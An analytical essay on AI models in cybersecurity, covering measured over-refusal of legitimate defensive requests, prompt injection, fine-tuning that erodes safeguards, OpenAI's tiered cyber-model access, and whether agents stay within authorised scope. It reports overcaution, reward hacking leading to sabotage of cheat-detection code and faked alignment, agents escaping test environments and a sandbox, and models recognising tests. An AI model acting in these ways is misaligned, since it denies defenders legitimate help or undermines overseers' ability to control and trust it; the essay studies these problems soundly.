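*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security requests. It used 2,390 such requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

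The models refused some kinds of requests much more often. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing off its weak points before an attack, and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

All three models date from 2024, so current ones may behave quite differently. The researchers also counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, and they used a program that searched for typical phrases to find refusals.

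The subject of a request seems to matter more to whether it is refused than any particular word in it. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, and the rest 11.2%. Campbell and colleagues call this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but their overall refusal rate implies that only about 5% of requests contained such words, accounting for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. One of their classifiers, which used only these words and claims of authorisation, predicted refusals little better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Another, which used a numerical representation of each request's meaning, scored 0.83.

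Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Requests with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When the researchers rewrote those requests to remove the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a claim of authorisation with an offensive word, but its other percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

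Campbell and colleagues suspect that models treat claims of authorisation as a sign of trickery because attackers often make them too. Treating them this way is partly reasonable. If 10% of senders are attackers, and attackers claim authorisation twice as often as defenders do, then about 18% of the people making the claim are attackers. Anyone can type such a claim, so it is poor evidence of permission, and in this example it should make the model slightly more suspicious.

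### Losing safeguards in fine-tuning

A developer who wants fewer refusals can fine-tune a model on security material, but this can also remove protections the developer wanted to keep. Mayoral-Vilches cites *CyberLLMInstruct*, a dataset of 54,928 synthetic instructions and responses that imitate malicious requests. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15 after supervised fine-tuning on this dataset.

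Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. Security tools are especially vulnerable because much of what they read may come from attackers. For example, a phishing email could tell the triage agent to mark the email as harmless, and having an agent that obeyed would be worse than having none.

If the fine-tuning examples contain no refusals or injection attempts, the training doesn't reward the model for keeping its earlier caution. Developers can mix in examples of the behaviour they want to preserve and repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. The result for one dataset doesn't show that every security model loses its safeguards.

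Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct did better on a different test. Weerawardhena and colleagues gave it 400 malicious prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark covering many kinds of harm, and it refused or answered safely 92% of the time. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse. Adding LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens both prompts and answers, raised the Cisco model's rate to 99%.

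The Cisco team gave the model no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning, and didn't train it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 92% therefore applies to fairly direct requests, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. HarmBench also doesn't measure whether the model is useful to defenders, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. The report gives no figure for how many legitimate security requests the model or the filter blocked. A buyer would need both figures to choose between the two setups.

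### One cautious model, or one without limits

If everyone gets the same cautious model, nobody can obtain a more dangerous version by lying about their job or stealing an account. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was training its models to avoid harmful requests while keeping them useful for teaching and defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI had reason to worry because its models' score on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into prepared systems to find hidden text, had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

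The burden of refusals falls on defenders who have to use approved tools. Attackers can switch to another model, as Campbell and colleagues point out, so a refusal prevents only the harm that the other model couldn't have helped them do. That may be almost none if the request is for an explanation of a well-known attack, but a great deal if it is for an exploit that only the most capable models can write.

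Some developers deliberately leave their models uncensored. The DeepHat family of models, formerly WhiteRabbitNeo, was built this way for offensive security work, including writing exploits. In Cisco's tests, the 7-billion-parameter version matched flaws to weakness types correctly 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o mini. A company can run a model of this size on its own machines, without asking permission or sending its data elsewhere.

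Mayoral-Vilches argues that much security work requires this kind of independence because it is done on classified or isolated networks that can't connect to an outside provider. He also worries that a few AI companies are accumulating the passwords and server names of organisations around the world. His company stands to gain from this argument too, but the problem of isolated networks is real.

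But that argument supports private models, which don't have to be unrestricted. An organisation can install a model with safeguards on an isolated network. Once a developer publishes an unrestricted model's weights, nobody can take them back from a criminal or see how the criminal uses them. I think the case for publishing unrestricted models is reasonable when they are small and similar ones already exist, but much weaker when a model can break into systems that no other public model can.

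### More permissive models for vetted users

OpenAI moved towards a third approach in April 2026. It planned to rely less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). That month it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of people and hundreds of security teams.

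In the earlier example, verification lowers q, the share of attackers. If checks cut q from 20% to 1%, the average value of answering rises from −1 to +0.9 for the same request and model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and illustrates them with two requests. The first is for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, a filter may flag the conversation, or GPT-5.5 may decline and offer a scanner or detection rules instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

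The second request is to use that exploit to run a command on a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and suggests a check that doesn't involve an attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, writes an attack program and tests it on the local copy. Nothing in the printed request shows that the user owns the live server. Whether the model complies depends on what OpenAI already knows about the customer and on the monitoring that comes with the account.

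The refusals in these examples come from a classifier and from the model itself. The classifier is a filter outside the model that OpenAI can relax for a particular account, while the model's own tendency to refuse comes from its training. OpenAI says that trusted access reduces classifier refusals. It also says that it "primarily trained" GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive and did not intend to make it significantly more skilled.

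OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for authorised attack work. OpenAI acknowledged that its filters on GPT-5.6 Sol could block legitimate defensive work, and said that Daybreak Blue removes them. But GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed only 2% of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, in an OpenAI test described in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and which only Red customers could use, completed 95%. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%.

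On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed all but one of the tasks (95%) in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra, the general model, refused them all even with Blue access. The test must therefore have had about 20 tasks, so the 95% is a rough estimate, but the difference between the two models is clear.

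This lends some support to a complaint from some security researchers, who say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays the complaint from a TechCrunch report. OpenAI could answer that Blue is meant to exclude writing attack chains. But a small firm that needs to prove a flaw is exploitable, and can't get Red access, has the same problem as the students in the competition.

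OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many. Its rating makes this stronger evidence that the model helps defenders than a score on OpenAI's own benchmark would be. The result doesn't show that restricting access was necessary or that it keeps attackers out.

Vetting establishes who the customer is, but a legitimate employee can still attack the wrong system, and an approved account is worth stealing. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger login protection for people with access to its most permissive models. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, by default, OpenAI also accepts programmatic requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks.

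A vetted customer may also give others access to the model. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). An analyst using such a product depends on the vendor's checks as well as OpenAI's.

OpenAI has disclosed the aims of this training more clearly than its methods, and its disclosures don't show that the cyber models were trained with RLHF. In its post on GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI doesn't say how it made the model more permissive. It could have used supervised fine-tuning, preference data or reinforcement learning with some other grader. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which confirms that it used reinforcement learning but not that the reward came from human comparisons.

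OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more often when a user's account has been flagged as potentially high risk, so developers don't necessarily need a separate model for each level of trust.

### Does good behaviour in chat carry over to agents?

A chat model can refuse a request at the start, but an agent with access to tools may accept a legitimate task and face the important decision much later. For example, it may find a password that opens a system outside the agreed test, and it has to recognise that using the password would go too far.

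Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of making the right decision at each of 200 steps, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 82% chance of completing the task without a mistake.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether chat training carries over to other settings. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage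 the code 12% of the time.

The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who looked only at the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the model from cheating. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, also helped. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour. One interpretation is that a model learns to ignore what people want more generally only when its cheating goes against instructions.

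The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often, because the researchers deliberately told the model about the cheats and chose environments where they would work. It still gives a concrete reason to distrust chat results as evidence of how a model behaves as an agent. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies, suggesting that a model that finds enough shortcuts learns to treat the grader as separate from the task, and that the resulting behaviour can survive later safety training.

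Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct scored 92% on HarmBench, which tests a model's answers to single chat prompts. That score is weak evidence of how the model would act if it were given a command line and a list of servers.

Agents can also stop too soon. Campbell and colleagues warn that when a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it, but an automated defender may fail silently and leave a system exposed. The defender's standing instructions will often say that it has authorisation, and such statements were associated with more refusals in their study. They didn't test any agents, so this is a prediction. It suggests developers should measure unnecessary stops as well as actions that go too far.

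### Staying within the authorised scope

Professional security testers agree in advance which systems they may attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ignored such a boundary during an internal evaluation when they got out of their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. The safeguards in place, including any refusal training, were not enough to stop them, though the incident doesn't show that RLHF caused the behaviour.

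OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". OpenAI measured this with ExploitGym Honeypot, a test that includes a service the agent can exploit but has no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Cyber went outside its scope in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and in none when OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment.

That is a drop from 551 runs in 10,000 to 7, a large improvement if it holds outside the test. There are two reasons for caution. The first is that the test was modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of that incident, according to The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop. The model may have learned to avoid this kind of trap in particular. A better test would use a different kind of boundary, such as a server that the agent may inspect but not change.

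The other is that models may recognise tests. Fouad Matin, who leads cyber preparedness at OpenAI, told reporters that this remains a concern, according to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*, citing The Verge. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those, but goes out of bounds in 0.7% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests. Its measured rate would be 0.07%, and its rate in actual use would be ten times higher. No published figures show whether GPT-6 Cyber behaves this way.

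OpenAI makes a similar point about its general model. A revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The revised card also has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded.

Controls outside the model apply whether or not it treats a situation as a test. If a firewall lets the agent reach only the agreed addresses, the agent can't attack other systems unless it gets past the firewall. More capable agents are more likely to do so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to patch its software and tighten its network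 restrictions. It recommends that people oversee high-risk work even when the agent runs in a sandbox.
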